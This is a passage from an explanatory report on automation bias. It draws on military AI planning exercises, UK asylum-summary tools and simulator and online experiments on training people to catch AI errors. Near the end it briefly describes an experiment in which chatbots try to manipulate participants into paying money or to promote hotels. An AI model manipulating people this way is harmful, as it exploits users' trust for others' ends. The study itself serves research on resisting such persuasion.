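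Some operators also lacked the knowledge to judge the recommendations. The scenarios included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers and space systems, and one staff sergeant told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Learning how the software fails would only partly help him, because he would still need to know what that equipment can do.

In the third exercise, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators tested tools that drew up whole courses of action. The best tool's plans were valid 97% of the time. People working without AI took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were valid, according to Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

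The comparison favoured the software in several ways, which Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had first reworked all the data so that its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

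The exercise also did not establish whether developers had fixed the weather problem. The simulation could not fully represent weather, and staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand, so a score of 97% is weak evidence that a tool would now avoid infrared weapons on a cloudy day.

Operators' trust in the tools rose during the exercise, Henley reported. Whether that was good depends on how well they could tell valid plans from invalid ones. Suppose an operator who rejects an AI plan replaces it with one of their own, and let h be the share of their own plans that are valid. Rejecting plans then improves the overall result only if

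(rate of rejecting bad plans) / (rate of rejecting good plans) > (1 − e)(1 − h) / (e × h)

With the 97% tool and h at 48%, the operator must reject bad plans at more than 35 times the rate of good ones. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, the ratio is about 2.5. Greater trust was therefore probably justified for the best tool, but could have been harmful if operators extended it to the others. The calculation is less relevant if operators repair plans instead of replacing them. One lieutenant described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point.

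In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the first three exercises in a larger one called MASH. It asked airmen and members of the Space Force to act as "expert evaluators", who stress-tested the software's logic and reported its limits to the developers seated behind them. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the developers made changes quickly and the organisers saw more and better plans in the second week. The account contains no error figures, and the operators had also had a week's practice by then. The data were still being analysed when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

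Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes how a later DASH added live measurements so that operators and companies could compare runs with and without the AI tools as they happened. This could keep people from giving too much weight to one striking failure, but only if the measurements cover errors as well as speed.

Researchers collected data on operators' performance and workload in the second exercise, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. But the Air Force's public accounts of these exercises don't report how often operators accepted a bad plan, or whether participants made fewer errors afterwards in their own squadrons.

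### Trial use beside the old procedure

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, tested two AI tools on live cases in 2024. One summarises the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. For each tool, the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had it with colleagues who did not.

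The summary tool had two eight-week trials. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 did not; in the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved 37 minutes a case. For both tools, reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion were sound with and without the tool.

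That result is only partly reassuring. The Home Office did not give the sample size. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the summary tool and 95 without it. Even if reviewers had checked all of them and found faults in 10% of each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 7 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a rise in faulty decisions from 10% to 15%.

The design also kept caseworkers from seeing the tool's known failures. Technical specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. This protected applicants and produced an estimate of e, but the trial could not measure how often caseworkers would accept a wrong summary. Caseworkers may also have come to think the tool was more reliable than it was, because they saw only summaries that had passed a check.

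The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing caseworkers, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of their own automation bias. Caseworkers still had to read all the evidence, so to save time they must have been reading or rereading it faster. Some described the summary as a refresher, which would explain part of the saving. Less careful reading would also save time, and interviews can't establish whether that happened.

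Users found that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, a flaw that affects checking. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. The designers had omitted the references to keep the trial version simple. The Home Office recommended fixing the limitations before a full launch and monitoring accuracy and use afterwards. It did not report on participants' error rates after the trials ended.

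### Reviewing errors after launch

The search tool went to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026. A week before the summary tool's launch, the Home Office minister Alex Norris answered a parliamentary question about error rates by citing the 2024 trial, in which specialists had removed 9% of summaries and 23% of users were not fully confident in the rest (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Eight days later, Norris said that experts were still testing the search tool, that staff could report its errors to a dedicated inbox, and that the department was setting up the same arrangements for summaries.

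An inbox collects only the errors that somebody notices, and recording disagreements has the same weakness. According to the National Academies, some self-driving car systems save data when the human driver and the AI disagree. An office could do the same whenever a caseworker overrides the software, but it would have no record of the wrong advice that caseworkers accepted.

Experts can find those errors by checking a random sample against the original transcripts. Open Rights Group, the campaign group that published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, released figures on such checks in October 2026, drawing on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. It found that experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the 2024 trial. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth,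 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked (22%) failed, although the reviewers may have applied a different standard from the specialists in the trial.

Open Rights Group, which wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, also objects that nobody routinely checks the summaries for quality. Norris pointed to regular checks on interviews and decisions, which cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents. These checks could catch a decision that a bad summary had distorted, but only if the reviewer reads the transcript.

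A sample of 203 summaries is large enough to show that failures are common, but it has only an 18% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 1,000. If reviewers add cases where caseworkers expect trouble, such as interviews conducted through two interpreters, they should count those cases separately so that they don't distort the overall failure rate.

The failed summaries could also show how well caseworkers catch mistakes. If caseworkers had those 45 summaries when they decided the claims, reviewers could count how many of the decisions repeated the error. That share would be a direct estimate of *a* from real work, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The published figures cover the summaries but not the caseworkers' decisions, so they don't show whether people who took part in the trials now make fewer errors than their colleagues.

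### Reliance drills

An organisation can test this directly with a reliance drill, in which it gives staff some deliberately wrong AI output and records whether they notice. Airport security services similarly show screeners fake threats. Neither the Home Office's evaluation nor the Air Force's accounts of DASH 3 and MASH describe a drill of this kind. The Home Office could have used the rejected summaries for one, by showing them to caseworkers in a training exercise with the full transcripts available.

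To run a drill, a small team in the housing office could take closed applications and prepare AI recommendations, most of them right and some containing the shared-name error. The team would mix these cases into caseworkers' normal work and record who opens the payroll record and what each person decides. Before any letter goes out, the team would withdraw the test case and tell the caseworker the result. Caseworkers should know in advance that the office runs drills, but not which cases are tests.

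Recording what caseworkers check as well as what they decide helps the office choose a remedy. Caseworkers who never open the payroll record may need more time or a clearer prompt. Those who open it and still accept the wrong earnings probably need to learn what to look for.

Drills need more cases than a single team can supply in a week. To detect a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers accept, with reasonable reliability, an office needs about 90 wrong recommendations in each group it compares. If 30 caseworkers in each group receive one a month, that takes three months. The drill needs to run somewhat longer in practice, because repeated results from the same person provide less information than results from different people. Sending more wrong recommendations would speed up the drill but make the software look worse than it is. If 5% of its normal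 advice is wrong and the office plants an equal number of errors, caseworkers see nearly twice the true error rate and may become too suspicious.

An office could also run a drill with planted errors to compare caseworkers who helped evaluate the software with colleagues who only read the findings. Some errors should be of kinds that the evaluators never encountered, since people who have memorised a list of faults may be no better at spotting a fault that isn't on it.

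## Simulator experiments in which operators met failures during training

Since the 1990s, psychologists have run tests much like reliance drills, using simulators in which an automated aid sometimes fails. Several of these experiments compared people who had experienced failures during training with people who had only heard that failures were possible. The researchers created the faults themselves, so they always knew the right answer.

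### A spacecraft with a fault-finding aid

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulation called AutoCAMS, in which one person supervises the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within range until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid called AFIRA then raises an alarm, gives a diagnosis and lists the steps for dealing with the fault. The operator orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis is right. Meanwhile, the operator must record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

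Tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. Because the clicks show what a person looked at, the researchers used them to measure two kinds of checking. They counted clicks per minute while the aid was silent to measure how closely someone watched for faults that it might miss. After an alarm, they calculated what share of the readings relevant to the aid's diagnosis the person opened before ordering the repair. Someone who opened two out of four relevant readings would score 0.5.

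### What missed alarms taught

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students but excluded the results of one who had ignored the instructions. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand, then learned to use AFIRA on another day. The researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.

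For half the students, AFIRA then worked perfectly on all ten training faults. For the other half it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had failed to detect. The 100-minute test contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure in the test | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed alarms |
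|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Share of relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The exposed group did much better than the warned-only students on the first missed fault. The percentages correspond to about eight people out of ten and two out of eleven, so the true gap could be much narrower or wider than 62 points, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. By the second missed fault, the warned-only students had experienced a failure themselves and did almost as well as the exposed group.

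Exposure in training therefore mainly prevented the first mistake. If 100 operators in each group behaved like these students, exposure would prevent about 62 errors at the first missed alarm and four at the second. This benefit matters much more when the first failure could kill someone than when it would only waste a few minutes' work.

The benefit of meeting failures in training might last longer in office work. In AutoCAMS, operators soon notice a missed fault because the oxygen or pressure leaves its safe range. A housing caseworker who wrongly refuses an application may never learn of the error, and so may repeat it. Caseworkers who were only warned about failures would then have no first failure to learn from, and the gap between them and those who met failures in training might persist.

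The false diagnosis came last, after every student had already encountered at least two missed alarms. About 74% followed it anyway, and the opening calculation of total errors uses this figure as the rate of accepting wrong advice. The two groups did equally badly, but with so few people, the margin of error on the difference is about 36 percentage points, so this result alone can't rule out a useful effect of the training.

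Over the first nine faults, students who later caught the false diagnosis opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading needed to disprove it just before doing so.

### Learning about one kind of failure

In a companion experiment, also with 24 participants, the Berlin group used false diagnoses as the training failures instead. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, exposed participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning. They did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent, although this result came from an exploratory analysis. Exposure did not eliminate the errors, and about 21% of all participants followed a false diagnosis in the test.

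Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn about the kind of failure they have met, not about the system as a whole. Training with missed alarms led operators to watch for more of them, while training with false diagnoses led operators to check diagnoses.

A later experiment with 45 people, using another process-control simulation, tested this after a longer gap. One group trained for three and a half hours with an aid that never failed, another with an aid that made false diagnoses, and a third with an aid that missed faults. A week later, all three groups faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. The group that had trained with the aid that missed faults relied very heavily on the aid when it gave a false diagnosis. False diagnoses caused far more operator errors than missed faults. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

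Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover each function of a system and the ways in which it can fail. Suppose the housing software also flags applications with missing documents. Caseworkers who have seen it attach the wrong person's earnings may open the payroll record more often, but they probably won't look harder for missing documents that it failed to flag. Officials who evaluated only the earnings check probably wouldn't either.

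They also consider this kind of learning desirable because it lets people trust the functions that work and check those that don't. It could reduce the acceptance of wrong advice (a) without increasing the rejection of right advice (r).

### How long the lesson lasts

The Berlin group then tested whether a long run of correct advice would undo the effect. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported the results, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gave a fuller account of the same experiment, which involved 88 engineering students. All the students received a warning to check the aid and practised with it while it worked correctly. The aid then gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Every student later received a false diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones.

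| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier false diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier false diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Exposure to a single failure seems to have cut the error rate by about three quarters, but the evidence is fragile. If one more exposed student had followed the false diagnosis, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the 5% level. Nearly all of the difference also came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. Among those who had seen 20, the count was three errors against two. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but groups of 22 are too small to show that the protection lasted.

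The data on checking are more encouraging. In the two-hour sessions, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink over time. The early-failure group did not take significantly longer to decide.

Trust fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered, while checking remained high throughout. Reichenbach and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the trust lost through one false diagnosis. An office that used a trust survey to decide when to repeat its training could therefore conclude that the training no longer had an effect when staff were still checking carefully.

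These sessions lasted a few hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months or years in real work, and say they could not tell how the shorter period had affected their results.

### Checking without noticing

Training that makes people check more will help only if they take in what they see. Manzey and colleagues studied this in an earlier experiment with 56 engineering students, published in the same paper. Fourteen worked without an aid, and 42 had one of three versions of AFIRA. The first only gave a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student had approved them. All 42 had been explicitly warned to check the aid's diagnoses, but none had seen it fail.

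The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a false one. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the false diagnosis, with no significant difference between the versions. Of the 14 students who faced the same fault without an aid, 13 identified it correctly. The students therefore had the skill to diagnose the fault, but the warning was not enough to make them use it.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the false diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading once the data contradicted the aid, while those who followed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who followed it had looked at the readings without paying attention.

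In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not recall them correctly, and three of those four described a gas flow as normal when it had been much lower. The remaining student knew that the data contradicted the aid but accepted its diagnosis anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 who caught the error, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

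The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Faulty memory could explain part of it, since someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may later misremember the readings as fitting it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers similarly found that pilots in airline-style simulations often "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. In either case, a log showing that a caseworker opened the payroll record does not prove that they compared the figures.

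In the experiment with 56 students, those with an aid also verified diagnoses less thoroughly when doing so took more effort. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis took only two readings to verify, but completed 91.1% of the necessary steps when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. Most of the drop came from students whose aid carried out the repairs for them.

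Despite these mistakes, the students did better with the aid than without it. The warning had not made them reject good advice. They were right almost every time the aid was right, so r was close to zero. Even after the warning, 43% of students followed the false diagnosis, but only one diagnosis in 19 was false, so the total error rate was about 2%. Students working by hand got about 9% of diagnoses wrong.

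### Explanations, crews and accountability

Exposing operators to failures is hard to arrange, so it would be useful to know whether explaining automation bias to them works as well. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two relevant experiments that used a simplified flight simulator. Students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. An automated monitor signalled when to respond to a gauge or a point on the route. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

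The first experiment, with 80 students, measured how much the monitor itself contributed to the errors. The monitor failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Those who had it underestimated its reliability, believing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can therefore rely on a system to watch for events even when they underestimate its reliability. Students with the monitor still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it.

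In the second experiment, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could verify the monitor's directives and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to verify them, but first learned about automation bias, the two types of error it causes and how to avoid them. Each student or pair then had six chances to make each type of error.

| Instructions | False directives followed, out of 6 |
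|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must verify | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must verify, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 (43%) |

The explanation significantly reduced commission errors compared with either of the other instructions. The order to verify had no reliable effect on its own, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message from the monitor. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a 2000 journal article, *Automation bias and errors*.

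The difference may arise because a directive reminds people to check when it matters, while an event that the monitor misses gives them no reminder, so they have to watch all the time. In the Berlin experiment, students who had experienced missed alarms did watch more, which suggests that experience can make people watch more where an explanation could not. But the experiments used different tasks and participants, and none directly compared exposure with an explanation of automation bias.

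Skitka did not report how often each group rejected correct directives in the second experiment, so the effect on total errors is uncertain. If 6% of directives are false, as in the first experiment, the fall from 64% to 43% would prevent about 12 errors per 1,000 directives. If people also rejected 1.3 percentage points more of the correct directives, the added errors would cancel that gain.

Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. In each pair, one student operated the controls while the other helped watch the screen and did multiplication problems. This suggests that a colleague who merely watches the same summary adds little protection. The experiment did not test the independent second check that the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric matches, because both students looked at the same display and shared responsibility for it.

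Accountability has a similarly mixed record. Mosier and colleagues asked professional pilots to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, regardless of what the researchers had told them. Those pilots may already have been more careful, so the finding does not show that an agency can produce the same behaviour by making officials sign for their decisions.

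### Whether training can prevent automation bias

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also found the bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams.

The experiments support the review if "prevented" means eliminated. Some participants made errors after every kind of training, including 18% of the students who had practised with missed alarms and then faced another. Neither being told to verify nor having a partner made a measurable difference. Some students opened the right readings and still accepted the wrong answer, so an instruction to check can fail even when people obey it.

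But the claim is too strong if it means that training cannot reduce automation bias. Exposure to missed alarms greatly reduced the first omission error, an early false diagnosis reduced later commission errors, and Skitka's explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with the mildest instruction. The first and third of these results were published before the review. Manzey himself was later more hopeful, writing with colleagues in 2012 that direct experience of failures might be an effective countermeasure.

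The size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence. Among students who had never met a false diagnosis, the share who followed one ranged from 20% to 74% across the three Berlin experiments that reported it. The participants were similar and the simulator was nearly the same, so details such as the choice of fault probably matter a great deal. Most students also had only one chance to make the critical error, so these rates do not show how often a particular person would make it over many cases.

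The participants differed from officials in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Most were young volunteers from engineering or psychology courses with no career at stake, which might make them less careful than caseworkers. But the Berlin students had just spent hours learning to diagnose the faults by hand, and they had no backlog of cases. Officials without that knowledge, like some of the operators in the DASH exercises, would probably gain less from meeting failures.

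AFIRA was also much easier to check than a language model. It chose from a short list of faults, each with its own symptoms, and the readings clearly contradicted its false diagnoses. An analyst reading an AI-written intelligence summary has no such list, and may have to read every source document to check it. Wrong chatbot advice has also misled physicians who had training in AI, so teaching people about newer systems does not remove the problem either.

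AFIRA's missed alarms and false diagnoses were clearly separate failures of separate functions, whereas a language model makes many kinds of error through one function, writing text. Someone who has caught it inventing a source might check its dates and figures too, or only its sources. The simulator experiments give a reason to expect that people would check only the sources, but the experiments did not test a language model.

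## Experiments that taught people where an AI model goes wrong

The simulator operators learned about failures mainly by encountering them. In most experiments with machine-learning models, researchers instead told participants about the errors. The participants were usually members of the public recruited online. Some learned only that the system makes errors, others how often it makes them, and others in which kinds of case. In the housing office example, knowing which cases to check reduced errors, while general suspicion could add to them. The experiments partly support that distinction, but few measured both kinds of mistake.

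### Knowing that errors happen

In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose suitable job applicants using a dashboard that analysed the applications and made recommendations. One group received only general information about the system. Another also learned that the system could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. Within each group, some participants saw highly summarised data and others saw more detail.

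Participants who had learned about system errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who had been reminded of their responsibility did not. Mosier and colleagues saw a similar result when they made pilots accountable for their performance. A ministry may therefore change caseworkers' behavior more by telling them the software makes mistakes than by telling them "you are responsible for the final decision."

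It is less clear whether the warning led to better choices. People who checked more also selected more suitable applicants, but careful people might do both without any warning. The warned group rated their own decisions more highly, but this does not show that the decisions were better. Kupfer and colleagues recommend warning users about errors and showing them less summarised data.

A warning of this kind is the simplest form of AI literacy training. Longer lessons also predate the spread of chatbots. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied how such lessons affect the public's use of a model's advice.

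### Knowing how often

People can use a model's accuracy figure to decide whether to accept its advice by default. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ran large randomised experiments on how such figures affect laypeople. They recorded how often people changed a prediction to match the model's and how much they said they trusted the model. According to a later summary in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, the accuracy that people saw for themselves significantly affected both.

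People who aren't told how accurate an AI is can misjudge it badly. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right eight times out of ten. On average, participants thought it had been right about 5.8 times. They decided correctly 64% of the time, while always following the AI would have scored 80%. They might have done much better if they had been told the AI's accuracy and believed it.

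He and colleagues left the figure out because, like other laboratory scores, it may not hold for new kinds of data. For language models, the usual figures are also hard to interpret. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a score of 85% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, would mean to an everyday user, and suggests simpler summaries of how a model is likely to perform. Even from a clear and correct figure, a caseworker can't tell which recommendations to check.

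### Knowing which cases

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of a model's weak spots. Their 225 online participants sorted hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone and 50 saw an AI's answers. Of those 50, 25 also saw a description whenever a case belonged to a group that the AI often got wrong. The description might give the AI's accuracy on that type of case as only 20%, or name two species that it often confused.

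The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control its errors. Each participant saw 20 ordinary cases and ten from two groups where the AI was weak. The AI got 19 of the ordinary cases right but only three of the other ten. Every participant who had an AI was told that it was 90% accurate, although it was right in only 73% of the cases they saw.

| Task | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone |
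|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | About 14 percentage points higher |
| Birds | About 8 points higher |
| Satellite images | No significant difference |

These gains combine the effect of the AI with that of the descriptions. People who saw the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than those who had only the AI's answers, in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

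The descriptions clearly prevented over-reliance in one group of cases, photographs of two similar woodpeckers. People who had only the AI's answers accepted its mistakes and did worse on these photographs than people working alone. People who also saw the description avoided that loss because they knew which two birds the AI confused and could look at the photograph again to choose between them.

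For hotel reviews, the description explained that the AI was usually wrong about very short reviews and those with many exclamation marks, but not how to recognise a fake. Participants did no better on these reviews than people without the descriptions. Yet they could have been right in seven cases out of ten by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer, since there were only two options.

Under-reliance may have fallen too. On the ordinary hotel reviews, where the AI was nearly always right, people who saw only its answers scored about 14 points higher than people working alone, and those who also saw descriptions scored about 21 points higher. The difference between 14 and 21 was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with Cabrera and colleagues' suggestion that people who know where a system fails may trust it more elsewhere. This knowledge could reduce both a and r.

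The descriptions appeared on screen beside the relevant cases, so participants did not have to remember them or recognise when they applied. An official who learned the same facts in a training course would have to do both.

### Turning a model's errors into rules

Training people on an AI's weak spots requires finding them first. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this step with a method called IntegrAI, which looks for groups of cases in which people misjudge when to use the AI. These are not always the cases where the AI makes the most errors. For example, if everyone already ignores the AI on foggy photographs, a lesson about fog would not help them.

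The method has four steps:

1. **Record people's decisions.** Some people do the task alone and others do it with the AI but without training. For each case, the researchers record the correct answer, the AI's answer, a person's unaided answer, and whether a person with access to the AI used it.

2. **Find a region.** A model converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. A region contains the cases within a certain distance of a central point, and has one instruction attached to it: use the AI or ignore it. The computer adjusts the centre, the size and the weight of each number to find the region with the largest gain:

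 gain = errors people make there now − errors they would make by following the instruction

Suppose people ignore the AI on 100 photographs of empty roads at night and misjudge 30 of them, while the AI misjudges ten. An instruction to use the AI there would gain 20 correct judgments. The computer then looks for another region, counting only the gain it would add to that of the rules already found. It rejects regions that are too small, too large or too mixed. In one test, a region had to contain between 1% and 20% of all cases, and its instruction had to be the better choice for at least 80% of the cases in the region.

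3. **Describe the region in words.** A language model receives 15 examples from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a description that separates them. The computer then looks for an outside case that fits the description well and an inside case that fits it badly, and the language model revises the description to deal with both. In the researchers' example, the first attempt described highways at night in various kinds of weather. A counterexample showing a busy city street led to a better version, which specified that the highway was uncongested.

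4. **Teach the rule.** The learner decides a case from the region and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the instruction, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tried this on two tasks. In the first, about 50 online participants in each condition looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. In the second, participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

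| Condition | Correct: traffic lights | Correct: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Practice with feedback, but no rules | 80.4% | Not tested |
| Lessons with rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Rules shown on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Lessons, and rules shown on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

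The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, or about one photograph in 20. Everyone who used the AI had already seen a summary of its accuracy, overall and for several types of image, so the lessons helped more than the summary alone. Learners also answered in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8.

The contribution of the rules themselves is uncertain, because learners who practised with feedback but never saw a rule were only 2.2 points behind, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points. People who took the lessons chose the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% for those who did not, so learning about the AI's weaknesses did not discourage them from using it. Mozannar and colleagues did not report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, so the extra uses could include wrong answers as well as right ones.

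The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often contained signs of uncertainty, such as a remark that the question lacked information, so people already knew when to be careful. That cue is missing when a model explains a wrong answer confidently.

All these models are now old, and lists of their weaknesses are no longer useful. The method could still help an agency whose software makes errors in recognisable groups of cases. The agency would need a record of officials' decisions with and without the software.

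### Looking for the errors oneself

Users can also find the weak spots themselves, as they would in a user evaluation. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants studied examples and wrote their own descriptions of where a simulated AI did well or badly. According to Mozannar and colleagues, only half of the participants described these areas correctly, and that half made significantly better decisions than the rest. The researchers therefore decided to automate the descriptions. The result also gives agencies a reason to share an evaluation's findings with every official, including those who took part in it.

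A hotel-review experiment by He and colleagues tested something closer to evaluation. Its 234 participants judged ten reviews with the AI's advice, then eight more, then another ten. For 177 of them, the middle eight were a debugging exercise. The AI highlighted the words behind each verdict, and participants corrected the highlights and decided whether the verdict was right. They then learned whether the verdict was right and which highlights they should have changed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without this exercise or any feedback.

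| Participants who did the debugging exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Kept their own wrong answer when the AI was right | 62% | 70% |
| Gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 36% | 39% |

The second row measures under-reliance and the third over-reliance, counting only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. Both got worse, though only under-reliance changed much. Because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, people also had more chances to err by keeping their own wrong answer than by switching to a wrong one from the AI.

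The exercise may have given participants a misleading sample, because the AI was wrong in half of the debugging cases but only a fifth of the others. Under-reliance increased most among participants who saw the AI's failures first. They went from keeping 57% of their wrong answers to keeping 71%. He et al. suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little. An agency that collects difficult cases for officials to test should therefore also tell them how often the system fails in ordinary work.

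This result is weaker evidence against user evaluation than it first appears. The changes in reliance did not differ significantly between people who did the exercise and people who did not, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. The study was meant to last 30 minutes but took participants 51 on average. The exercise also covered only eight cases, and it taught people to correct highlighted words in a task where even the right words are poor evidence. It had little in common with a caseworker discovering that software confuses applicants who share a name.

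### Lessons about language models

Most recent lessons about language models have been general, because the models' errors don't fall into a few stable groups. The effects on over-reliance have been inconsistent. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several ways of improving people's use of language-model advice on two types of task. The results varied between the tasks, and measures that reduced over-reliance could increase under-reliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 experiment with students whose result is in its title, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Both results could be right, because managing one's use of a model well and rejecting its wrong answers are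 different skills.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more active lesson. One group played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that people would prefer. The lesson included examples of bias and manipulation. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money without giving a cause, or promoted certain hotels.

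Those who had taken the lesson rated their AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower, although the true reduction could plausibly be from 4% to 65%. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so a general loss of trust probably does not explain the difference.

People can resist persuasion without spotting an error. The donation chatbot was raising money for a real charity, and refusing it was not a mistake in the way that paying the manipulative chatbot was. Persuasion fell somewhat in all three situations, so the lesson may have made people harder to persuade whether or not the request was good. In the terms used for advice, a might have fallen while r rose. Fan and colleagues did find a hint of better judgement. Among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the manipulative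 chatbot.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

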